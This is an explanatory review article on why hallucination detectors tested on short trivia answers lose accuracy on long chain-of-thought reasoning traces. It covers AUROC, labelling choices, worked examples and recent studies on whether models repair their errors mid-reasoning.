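# Why hallucination detectors validated on short answers break on long reasoning traces

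## What hallucination detectors do and how they are tested on short answers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hallucinate when they produce output that is false or unsupported by the evidence available to them. That evidence may be a document in the prompt, the wording of the question, or what the model retained from its training text. Definitions vary slightly. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, require the content to be fluent as well as inaccurate or unsupported, while Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. Under either definition, hallucinations are hard for a reader to recognize from their wording alone.

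Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials the model answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of such errors partly to grading. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. Such errors have since become less common, but they still occur. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%.

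### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) write this as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C and returns a trace T and an answer A. One of their examples is a word problem about how many blue golf balls a juggler has, if half of the juggler's 16 balls are golf balls and half of the golf balls are blue. The trace is 16 / 2 = 8 and 8 / 2 = 4, and the answer is 4.

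Users can get a trace from an ordinary model by adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models don't need this instruction because their developers have trained them to write a long trace before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples.

A step is one unit of a trace, and studies draw its boundaries differently. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as the smallest unit that the text itself marks off, such as a numbered line, a bullet point or a single inference. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counts every sentence as a step. By that count, traces from the three small models in the study averaged between 18 and 32 steps, and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 produced the longest.

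### Scoring an answer nobody can check

A hallucination detector scores how likely a model's output is to be a hallucination. It is used when a person or program must decide what to do with an answer to a new question and has no known correct answer to compare it with. Based on the score, a system can decline to answer, warn the user, or look the matter up before replying. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes one such score as ready for use as a safety gate in clinical workflows.

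Detectors fall into four broad families.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy. The method takes several answers from a model to the same question, groups them by meaning, and measures how widely they spread across the groups. A wide spread counts as a sign of hallucination.

Self-consistency also relies on repeated sampling, but it measures agreement among the outputs more directly, for instance by the share of samples that end in the same answer. If the model gives three different birthdays in three attempts, the score is low. Both self-consistency and semantic entropy miss a mistake that the model repeats every time, because the samples agree.

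Probes are small classifiers that developers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They need only one output to produce a score, but they require access to the activations and a set of past outputs labelled right or wrong to train on.

Verifiers are models that assess whether a solution is correct. Some give the whole solution one score, while others, known as process reward models, score every step. Verifiers were developed in work on mathematics with written steps, so the short-answer test matters mostly for semantic entropy, self-consistency and probes.

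### The standard test, from question to AUROC

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), who compared 19 methods in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, observe that researchers typically test them on isolated questions with short answers. The questions usually come from a dataset such as TriviaQA. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, collected some 95,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War; the reference answer is "The Guns of Navarone". Of 200 answers they examined by hand, about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles and another 4% were numbers.

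The question set was built as a reading test, with documents attached to each question. Detector researchers usually leave out the documents so that the model has to answer from what it learned in training. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that models given the documents made too few mistakes to study.

Their experiment illustrates the procedure. They drew 400 test questions from each of five sets, including TriviaQA, and asked the model to reply with "a single brief but complete sentence". For each question they sampled ten answers at temperature 1, which makes the choice of words fairly random, and computed semantic entropy from them. They then sampled one more answer at temperature 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best attempt. They gave GPT-4 the question, the reference answer and this last answer,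 and asked whether the two answers meant the same. If GPT-4 replied no, they counted the answer as an error. The semantic entropy score therefore measures how much the model's answers to a question vary in meaning, but it is tested against a label for one particular answer.

The label also records every wrong answer as an error, whatever its cause. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and wrongly answer KRAS G12D on the next. Misconceptions that the model learned from its training data and repeats consistently still count against the detector.

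The last step is to compare the scores with the labels. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct output. A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%, which many papers write as 0.5 and 1. To compute AUROC, researchers pair every wrong answer with every right one. A pair earns one point if the wrong answer scores higher, half a point if the scores tie, and nothing otherwise. AUROC is the total number of points divided by the number of pairs.

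For example, a model might answer six questions and get three wrong. A crude detector, which Kuhn and colleagues also tried, scores each answer by the number of different meanings among ten sampled answers to the same question. The wrong answers might score 6, 4 and 2, and the right ones 3, 2 and 1.

| | Right answer, score 3 | Right answer, score 2 | Right answer, score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, score 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
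| Wrong answer, score 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, score 2 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The points add up to 7.5 out of 9, an AUROC of 83%. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling all six would not change it.

By coincidence, Kuhn and colleagues reported the same figure for semantic entropy on TriviaQA. They used the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, which answered about half of the questions correctly. Its ten samples contained an average of 3.89 different meanings when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right, and counting meanings alone gave an AUROC of 79%. Farquhar and colleagues later reported an average AUROC of 79% for semantic entropy and 69% for a simple probe across 30 combinations of model and question set. The models are now dated (the later study used LLaMA 2, Falcon and an early Mistral), but these results established the method's reputation.

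Even on short answers, how far such numbers can be trusted depends a good deal on how the answers are labelled. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of the word sequence it shares with the reference, exceeded 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares labels of this kind with those from a language model acting as judge, which agreed much better with human annotators. One detector it tests uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model found its own words. For Mistral-7B on a set of real Google queries, this detector's AUROC fell from 85% to 58% when the judge supplied the labels, although the detector's scores for the answers were unchanged. Semantic entropy held up better. On TriviaQA, its AUROC fell from 73% to 71% for Mistral and rose from 77% to 83% for Llama 3.1.

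Every user of a detector must also choose a threshold, the score at which the system acts, and AUROC leaves this choice out. In the worked example, flagging every answer that scores 4 or more catches two of the three errors and raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 2 catches all three errors but also flags two of the three correct answers. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds on one group of questions to catch a chosen share of hallucinations, then measured the share caught on TriviaQA. With Llama 3 and semantic entropy, the share caught differed from the target by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the threshold also came from TriviaQA questions, and by 7.3 when it came from school mathematics problems. For SAPLMA, a probe that uses the activations at the answer's last token (a word or piece of a word), the difference grew from 4.6 points to 14.2. A good AUROC on trivia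 therefore does not guarantee that a threshold chosen there will work on other material.

### What the test takes for granted

The procedure rests on five assumptions, which are mostly sensible for trivia.

1. Each output makes one claim. "The Guns of Navarone" names a film, and that is all it does. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy suits sentences with a single proposition best. Bakman and colleagues contrast "Who is the author of the novel 1984?", which one sentence can answer, with "Who is George Orwell?", where the reply may hold several claims, some true and some false.

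2. An error has only one place to be. If the film is the wrong film, nobody has to search the output for the mistake.

3. The label covers the whole output. GPT-4's yes or no applies to everything the model wrote, because the model wrote only an answer.

4. The samples have meanings that a program can compare. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, and software can usually tell. Kuhn and colleagues checked their comparison model against 300 hand-labelled cases and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA.

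5. Outputs are of similar length. This is the shakiest of the five even for short answers: those in Farquhar and colleagues' main experiment averaged 96 characters, with a standard deviation of 70. *The Illusion of Progress* shows why it matters. Simple statistics of answer length, with no regard to content, often matched or beat detectors as elaborate as semantic entropy, so a detector can look good by tracking length.

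A reasoning trace violates all of these assumptions. The labels give some idea of how much traces differ from trivia answers. In the traces that Lu and colleagues collected from the distilled DeepSeek model, Claude 4.5 labeled 48% of the final answers as hallucinated, but only 14% of the steps.

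## Measuring how much accuracy a detector loses when the model reasons first

A detector that does well on trivia may do badly on reasoning traces because of their subject, since many come from mathematics. Researchers isolate the effect of reasoning by giving the same model the same questions twice, once with reasoning and once without. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* with eight detectors and four open models: Llama-3.1 in two sizes, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The Llama and Mistral models reason only when prompted. The DeepSeek model reasons by default, so they stopped it by inserting an empty trace before its answer. All four models came out in 2024 or early 2025 and are now well behind the best open models.

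### The multiple-choice pilot

Cheng and colleagues began with multiple-choice questions, which allow a very simple detector. Its score is the probability the model gives to the option letter it finally chooses. They compared answers the model gave immediately with answers it gave after writing up to 512 tokens of reasoning. Besides accuracy and AUROC, they recorded answer entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options and is low when nearly all of the probability is on one letter.

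These are the results for ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions. The last column follows from the accuracy.

| Model | Condition | Accuracy (%) | Answer entropy | AUROC (%) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct answer | 90.5 | 24.0 | 86.0 | 111 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning first | 97.7 | 6.6 | 77.4 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Direct answer | 67.4 | 67.7 | 78.2 | 382 |
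| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Reasoning first | 87.9 | 4.9 | 70.2 | 141 |

After reasoning, the DeepSeek model was more confident than Llama, although it made five times as many errors.

Llama's AUROC of 77.4% is based on only 27 wrong answers, so it could easily be ten points off in either direction. Results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 questions on academic and professional subjects, are more reliable because the models made many more errors. Llama still got about 1,180 questions wrong after reasoning, and its AUROC fell from 80.0% to 76.1%. The DeepSeek model still got about 3,180 wrong, and its AUROC fell from 71.8% to 64.2%. Cheng and colleagues also tried two other reasoning prompts, and AUROC fell with every prompt on every question set for both models.

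### Why answer entropy falls

A language model computes the probability of each word from all the text before it. That text is just the question when the model answers directly, but it also includes the model's own argument when it reasons first. The argument has usually reached an answer before the model writes the final letter, so the letter's probability shows how well it fits the argument. A wrong letter can therefore be as predictable as a correct one if the argument leads to it. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this implicit answer conditioning in *The Cost of Reasoning*.

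Wrong answers in the pilot fit this account. Without reasoning, the DeepSeek model tended to give them visibly lower probabilities than its other answers, but with reasoning it gave them similarly high ones. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning raised models' confidence in both right and wrong answers, and raised it more in the wrong ones.

Reasoning first can destroy the signal a detector relies on. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) asked vision-language models, which take images as well as text, 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. Answer entropy separated false yeses from true ones with an AUROC of 90% for the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B, but only 49% for the reasoning version, which is no better than guessing. Another reasoning model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, kept an AUROC of 72%, so the loss seems to depend on how developers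 train the model. Each AUROC is based on only 34 to 51 false yeses.

### Counting declines in the main study

Answer entropy is a simple signal, and most of the detectors in the main study use other information. In that study, models wrote free-text answers to questions from TriviaQA, PopQA and HaluEval, and summarized news articles from CNN/Daily Mail. Combining the four datasets with four models, three reasoning prompts, two labelling rules and eight detectors gave 768 configurations. AUROC was lower with reasoning in 440 of them.

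Cheng and colleagues tabulate the declines for seven detectors, each with 96 configurations. The last column below shows the average change in AUROC for the plain "step by step" prompt, calculated from the AUROCs in their appendix.

| Detector | What it uses | Declines out of 96 | Average change in AUROC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | The model's own judgement of whether other samples support the answer | 68 | −2.8 |
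| Sharpness | Token probabilities, adjusted with activations | 68 | −1.4 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 64 | −1.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Contradictions between the answer and other samples | 56 | −1.8 |
| Hidden Score | Activations from one output | 53 | −0.2 |
| EigenScore | The spread of several samples in activation space | 48 | −0.5 |
| Attention Score | Attention patterns from one output | 41 | +0.4 |

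Cheng and colleagues describe consistency-based detectors, including EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT-NLI, as more robust. If reasoning made no difference to a detector, random variation alone would lower its AUROC about half the time. EigenScore's AUROC fell in 48 cases, exactly half, so "robust" is fair if it means that reasoning has no consistent effect. Individual results still changed considerably. Under the same labelling rule, EigenScore's AUROC rose from 66% to 80% with Llama-3.1-70B on PopQA and fell from 65% to 55% with the DeepSeek model on HaluEval. Someone who uses one model on one kind of question could therefore see either a gain or a loss.

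That description fits SelfCheckGPT-NLI less well. Its AUROC declined in 58% of configurations, about the same as the overall rate, and dropped from 71% to 54% on TriviaQA with the DeepSeek model and labels based on word overlap. The Attention Score's AUROC declined least often, although Cheng and colleagues consider detectors based on internal states among the more fragile, so the counts don't support ranking detectors by family.

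Model size may matter more. SelfCheckGPT-Prompt lost 3 to 5 points on average with each of the three smaller models, but gained almost 2 with Llama-3.1-70B.

### How much weight 57% can bear

Accuracy declined in 440 of 768 cases, or 57%, but the denominator looks too large. The eighth detector, Verbalized Certainty, asks the model how sure it is, and the appendix has results for it in only 54 configurations. Its accuracy declined in 42 of those, and the other seven detectors had 398 declines, which adds up to exactly 440. The total should probably include only those 54 configurations for Verbalized Certainty, which would make it 726 and the share 61%.

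The choice of labelling rule affects the result more than this correction does. One rule marks an answer correct if its wording matches the reference, and the other if its meaning is close enough. For the seven detectors in the table, AUROC declined in 66% of configurations under the wording rule and in 53% under the meaning rule. The perplexity detector's AUROC on TriviaQA declined in 10 of 12 configurations under the wording rule and in 3 of 12 under the meaning rule. Both rules agreed with human judgement about equally well on 150 answers that two people checked by hand, so there is little reason to trust one over the other.

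The configurations are also far from independent. Three prompts share each baseline, so one baseline that happens to be high can produce three declines. Perplexity and Sharpness have nearly identical AUROCs throughout. There are only 32 combinations of model, dataset and labelling rule, and 57% of 32 is about 18. A fair coin lands heads at least 18 times in 32 tosses about 30% of the time. Counting only the 32 combinations understates the evidence, but treating all 768 configurations as separate experiments would greatly overstate it.

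The AUROCs in the appendix make the detectors look better than they are. None is below 50%, although the Hidden Score rises with correctness in some configurations and falls with it in others. Cheng and colleagues seem to have read each score in whichever direction worked, and choosing that direction requires labels.

The pilot is therefore stronger evidence of a loss than the main study. It shows a consistent fall in accuracy for one signal, the probability of the answer. For free-text answers, the average loss is small, and whether accuracy falls or rises depends on the model, the dataset and the labels.

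### The errors that remain may be harder

Reasoning changes which errors the model makes, so even a reliable fall in AUROC would not prove that reasoning damages a detector's signal.

Suppose a model makes 20 errors without reasoning. Ten are easy to detect, and the detector scores them above a correct answer 95% of the time. The other ten are hard, and it scores them above a correct answer only 65% of the time. The AUROC is 80%. Reasoning then corrects eight of the easy errors and two of the hard ones. With two easy errors and eight hard ones left, the AUROC is (2 × 95 + 8 × 65) / 10 = 71%. It has dropped nine points, although the detector is as good as before on each kind of error.

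It is plausible that a little reasoning is most likely to help with questions the model sometimes gets right, and that errors on those questions are the easy ones to detect. Reasoning may not correct errors the model makes consistently.

The set of problems a model gets wrong changes a great deal when it reasons first. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per problem from Qwen3-8B, a model whose reasoning mode users can switch on and off. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems with reasoning off and to 25 with reasoning on. The two groups had 21 problems in common.

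Lucky guesses should lower a detector's accuracy less when the model reasons first. A detector that reads only the model's output can't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, and Althoubi derives the resulting limit on AUROC for multiple-choice questions. If the model's accuracy is a and the chance of guessing right is c, the model answers a fraction K = (a − c) / (1 − c) of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses on the rest. The highest possible AUROC is then K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a. For the DeepSeek model on ARC-Challenge, with four options per question, the limit is about 92% without reasoning and 98% with it. The limit rose by six points while the measured AUROC fell by eight, so guessing can't explain the fall.

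### Separating the two causes

A paired design can separate a weaker signal from harder errors:

1. Run every question with and without reasoning, and label both answers.
2. Keep the questions that the model gets wrong both times and those it gets right both times.
3. Compute the AUROC of the first group against the second, once with the scores from each condition.

Both AUROCs now cover the same questions with the same labels, so any difference between them must come from the detector's scores. If the drop is smaller than it was originally, the questions whose answers changed between right and wrong caused the rest. A stricter version would also exclude questions where the model gave two different wrong answers.

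The sample for this design can be too small. Llama got only 27 ARC-Challenge questions wrong after reasoning, so at most 27 could be wrong in both conditions. The design needs large question sets that are hard enough for the model to still get questions wrong after reasoning.

Nobody has yet published exactly this comparison for the detectors in Cheng and colleagues' study, but three other results bear on the question.

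A detector can get worse even when reasoning does not improve the model's accuracy. Welch and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to identify breeds of cats and dogs. Step-by-step prompting lowered its accuracy slightly, from 79% to 76%, so it did not remove easy errors overall. Ranking the answers by their probability still worked much less well. The prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one, fell from 0.71 to 0.23.

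Welch and colleagues also changed the trace while keeping the answer fixed. They took 3,900 visual questions for which the trace mentioned the model's final answer, masked each mention, and recomputed the answer's probability. The prediction rejection ratio was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Masking the answer raised it to 0.48, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The answers and errors were identical with and without the mask, so harder errors can't explain the recovery. This is the clearest evidence that reasoning itself weakens the signal, at least for answer probability. The test was harder to interpret on mathematical questions, because random masking made the ranking much worse, perhaps by removing working that the answer depended on.

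Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide, with and without reasoning, using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in both conditions. Reasoning made wrong answers coincide more often in all nine comparisons, by a median of 12 percentage points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 64% to 77% across 94 shared problems. When wrong answers agree more often, a detector that relies on disagreement has fewer signs of error to detect. However, Althoubi did not restrict his AUROCs to shared problems, so the size of the resulting loss in accuracy is unknown.

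### Replications on newer reasoning models

Althoubi's experiment is also the closest 2026 counterpart to Cheng and colleagues' study. He ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and scored answers by their agreement across samples. On MATH-500, switching reasoning on lowered AUROC from 95% to 92% for the smaller model and from 96% to 94% for the larger. On four other question sets pooled together, it fell from 87% to 81% and from 89% to 83%, respectively. Quadrupling the model's size therefore did little to reduce the loss. The loss was not consistent across question sets, since agreement did worse with reasoning on only three of the five.

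The models also reasoned in his "off" condition, writing about 1,400 tokens per problem compared with 6,300 with the mode on, so the experiment compares long traces with shorter ones. This may be why Welch and colleagues found the opposite for agreement. On three of their four datasets, agreement ranked answers better when the model reasoned than when it answered directly. Some reasoning may make agreement more informative, and much longer reasoning may reverse part of that gain.

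*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a larger loss on long outputs. Reasoning raised precision by 78% but lowered AUROC by 23%, and AUROC fell more for specialized reasoning models than for models prompted to reason. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, improved by 61%.

That improvement agrees with *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which found reasoning models better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings. Calibration and AUROC can move in opposite directions. A model that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 50% because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. In the long-form study, higher precision statistically accounted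 for the better calibration, and reasoning had no significant further effect.

In some tests, detectors are more accurate when the model reasons first. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports that step-by-step prompting improved detection on TriviaQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but worsened it on code generation. It proposes that detection improved because the trace supplies extra evidence, such as whether the steps stay stable across samples and fit the final answer.

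A detector that reads the trace has to find that evidence among many uninformative steps. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) tests a filter that removes such steps before the trace reaches the detector. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, filtering raised the AUROC of an ordinary probe from 80% to 86%, and that of CCS, a probe that needs no labels, from 69% to 87%.

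## Deciding what counts as an error in a reasoning trace

Cheng and colleagues labelled only final answers, so their results don't show whether a detector can find a mistake in the reasoning itself. Testing for this requires labels inside the trace, and the choice of label changes the detector's score.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on many subjects. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps. Each solution received one label for its final answer and another for its first wrong step.

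| | Contains a wrong step | No wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 83 | 0 |
| Right answer | 24 | 130 |

Suppose a detector flags every solution that contains a wrong step and no others. Its AUROC is 100% if the labels mark wrong steps, but 92% if they mark wrong answers, because it also flags 24 solutions with right answers. A detector that flags every solution with a wrong answer and no others scores 89% if the labels mark wrong steps, although it can't locate any of those steps. These scores mean little unless the tester has said what the detector is supposed to find.

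### Five possible targets

1. A wrong final answer. One label covers the whole trace, whatever happened in the steps.

2. Any wrong step. Every step gets its own label. Lu and colleagues, for example, mark a step if it introduces incorrect or unsupported information.

3. The first wrong step. For Yeadon and colleagues, this is the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but a false claim made along the way is.

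4. A wrong step that later steps rely on. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* uses a strict version of this target: the 2026 study counts a segment as invalid only if its error prevents the model from reaching the correct answer.

5. A trace that has gone wrong as a whole. This label applies to everything the model has written up to a given step, so it can switch on at an error and off again at a correction. In the distilled DeepSeek model's traces, it was on at 28% of steps, about twice the share that introduced an error themselves.

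### One trace, five sets of labels

An invented example shows how far these targets can differ. A farm has 20 animals, all hens or cows, with 56 legs in total. Each cow eats 9 kg of hay a day, and the hens eat none. Hay comes in 15 kg bales. How many bales must the farmer buy for a week?

The farm has 8 cows, which eat 72 kg a day and 504 kg a week. That is 33.6 bales, so the farmer must buy 34. A model might write this trace instead:

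| Step | Text | Wrong step | First wrong step | Answer relies on the error | Gone wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose half of the animals are cows. | | | | |
| 2 | Then there would be 60 legs. There are only 56, so fewer than 10 animals are cows. | | | | |
| 3 | With c cows, 4c + 2(20 − c) = 56, so 2c = 36 and c = 18. | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| 4 | That is too many. 2 × 20 is 40, so 2c = 16 and c = 8. | | | | |
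| 5 | 8 cows eat 8 × 9 = 72 kg a day. | | | | |
| 6 | In a week they eat 72 × 7 = 514 kg. | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 514 / 15 is about 34.3, so 34 bales are not enough. | | | | Yes |
| 8 | The farmer must buy 35 bales. | | | | Yes |

The final answer is wrong, so a final-answer label marks the whole trace as an error. The other targets place the error at different steps. Step 3 is the first wrong step, but step 6 is the one that made the answer wrong. A detector that flags only one of these steps is therefore right under one target and misses the error under the other.

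Step 1 is easy to mislabel. "Half of the animals are cows" is false, so a program that extracts the claim without the word "suppose" will mark it as a hallucination, even though the model supposes it only to refute it in step 2. Such suppositions are common. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped how the steps depend on each other in 1,260 traces and found 161 proofs by contradiction and 2,514 patterns in which the model assumed one possibility after another.

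Steps 7 and 8 raise the question of whether to count errors carried over from earlier steps. The division in step 7 is correct, but its conclusion is false because the total from step 6 is false. Lee and colleagues call this a propagated error, as distinct from a direct error. A tester will find four wrong steps in the trace if both kinds count, but only two if propagated errors are excluded.

Suppose the bales weigh 20 kg instead. The farmer needs 26 of them whether the cows eat 504 kg or 514 kg, so the model can make the same slip in step 6 and still get the right answer. The final-answer label then changes from wrong to right. Step 6 is still wrong, and step 7 still relies on it, but under the strict rule in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, step 6 no longer counts as an error because it didn't prevent the correct answer. The label for the whole trace becomes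 unclear, because Lu and colleagues treat its value at the last step as a verdict on both the reasoning and the answer, and here the reasoning contains an error but the answer is correct.

Some of these labels are much harder to assign than others. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact first wrong step only 43% of the time, or 64% if a difference of one step counted as agreement. Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement. A low score for locating errors may therefore partly reflect uncertain labels.

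Final-answer labels can be wrong too. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and judged the reference answers to 16 of them incorrect or physically defective.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Solutions with correct final answers often contain wrong steps, especially on hard problems. *ProcessBench* (2024) found a wrong step in 3.5% of correctly answered mathematics solutions on its easiest problem set and 51.8% on its hardest. The models that wrote those solutions are now old. In the 2026 physics solutions, the share was 24 of 154, or 16%.

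These cases are rarely lucky guesses. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 errors by their role in the solution:

- Eight were in an exploratory branch, or the model repaired them before its conclusion.
- Seven were in side remarks that the answer didn't need.
- Seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't change the answer, like the hay total with 20 kg bales.
- Two undermined the argument for the answer.

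One of the last two concerned a mute on a violin bridge. Part of the question was whether a resonance frequency moves up or down. The model answered "down" and gave a falling amplitude as its reason. The frequency does fall, but it falls because the mute adds mass.

Flagging any of these 24 solutions is a false alarm for someone who only needs the answer, but a useful warning for a student who will learn from the solution, at least where the model didn't correct itself.

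### Wrong answers from sound steps

In the reverse case, the trace starts from a false fact. A model that gives the opening year of the Golden Gate Bridge as 1933 instead of 1937 can subtract correctly and still get the bridge's age wrong. *TRACE* (2026), a method that scores the quality of a trace's argument, gives high scores to some wrong answers of this kind. The paper's list of such failures also includes misread questions, outdated knowledge and picking the wrong option after correct reasoning.

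A detector that looks for faulty steps will miss many of these errors. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 67.1% of failed traces contained no false equation. In one, the model calculated correctly but multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem didn't call for. The study's detector flagged 12% of the traces that correctly carried out a wrong plan, but 18.3% of the traces with right answers. A misreading can count as a wrong step under Yeadon and colleagues' definition, since it is a false claim about the problem, but not under a definition limited to equations.

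False facts can also come from the question. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, planted about three errors in each of 863 questions on internet standards and sampled several answers to each. The answers met their criteria for hallucination on 484 questions (56%), and the model reliably rejected the errors on only 92 (11%). In the traces behind the hallucinated answers, the model adopted 26% of the planted errors and corrected or rejected the rest, but it also added about five false facts of its own per trace. Lu, Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes recognized an error in the question and then invented support for it anyway.

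A step that repeats an error planted in the prompt is supported by the prompt but factually false, so a tester must decide what a step has to be faithful to.

### How often models repair their errors

A wrong step is a good sign of a wrong answer only if models seldom correct their mistakes. The evidence on how often they do so seems contradictory at first.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, studied 484 wrong answers to mathematics problems from four open reasoning models. A judge model, GLM-4.7, was given each trace and the correct answer, and looked for a "thinking trap", which is the earliest bad assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification that restricts the reasoning after it. Minor arithmetic slips, such as step 6 in the hay example, don't count. The judge found a trap in 89% of the failures, ranging from 93% for the smallest model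 to 80% for the largest. Traps tended to come early, with 44% in the first fifth of the trace.

Chen and colleagues then cut traces at different points and let the models continue. The 20-billion-parameter model reached a correct answer 17.5% of the time when restarted at the trap, with the trap removed, and 6.7% when restarted at a later attempt at self-repair, with the trap still in place. The early commitment holds the model back, but it doesn't fully explain the failures, because more than 80% of the restarts failed even without it.

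The 89% is the share of failures that contain a trap. Someone predicting wrong answers needs the share of traps that end in failure, which this figure doesn't give. In preparing training data for their detector, Chen and colleagues discarded 1,019 of 4,680 traces (22%) because the trap label and the final answer didn't fit together. In 406 of these the model never escaped its trap but answered correctly, in 343 it escaped but answered wrongly, and in 270 it answered wrongly without a trap. Discarding them makes the training data cleaner but removes the cases in which the targets disagree.

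In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) also found that models made few corrections. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and located every point where the model reached a candidate answer. They called the text between one candidate and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

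This method can't detect repairs that happen before the first candidate answer, such as step 4 in the hay example. Lee and colleagues counted those as well. Models checked individual steps about 19 times per trace, but a final answer only 6 times. Of the steps that models explicitly corrected, 64% were already right before the correction and 84% were right after it.

Lee and colleagues also traced whether each wrong step in the reasoning models' traces affected the final answer. Only 14.4% led to a wrong final answer, 6.0% contributed to a right one, and 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. These shares depend on a language model's map of which steps support which. The map's F1 score, a combined measure of missed and spurious links, was 0.65 against human annotation. If the map misses a link, an error that affected the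 final answer can look unconnected to it, so 79.6% may be too high.

Models also recover well from errors that researchers insert. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the traces of nine open models, for instance by adding a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, and sampled eight continuations each time. When the change came 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B answered correctly in most of its continuations on 99% of problems, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so on 65%. The models usually needed extra text to recover, often beginning with an expression of doubt such as "Wait".

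The difference from the thinking-traps result probably comes from the problems. von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all of their models could solve, and most of the errors came from another model. Chen and colleagues used problems that at least one model failed, and the errors were the model's own. A model may easily reject another model's mistake on a problem it can solve, yet keep its own bad assumption on one it can't. Repair rates for inserted errors therefore shouldn't be used to predict how often models repair their own.

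### The written trace and the actual computation

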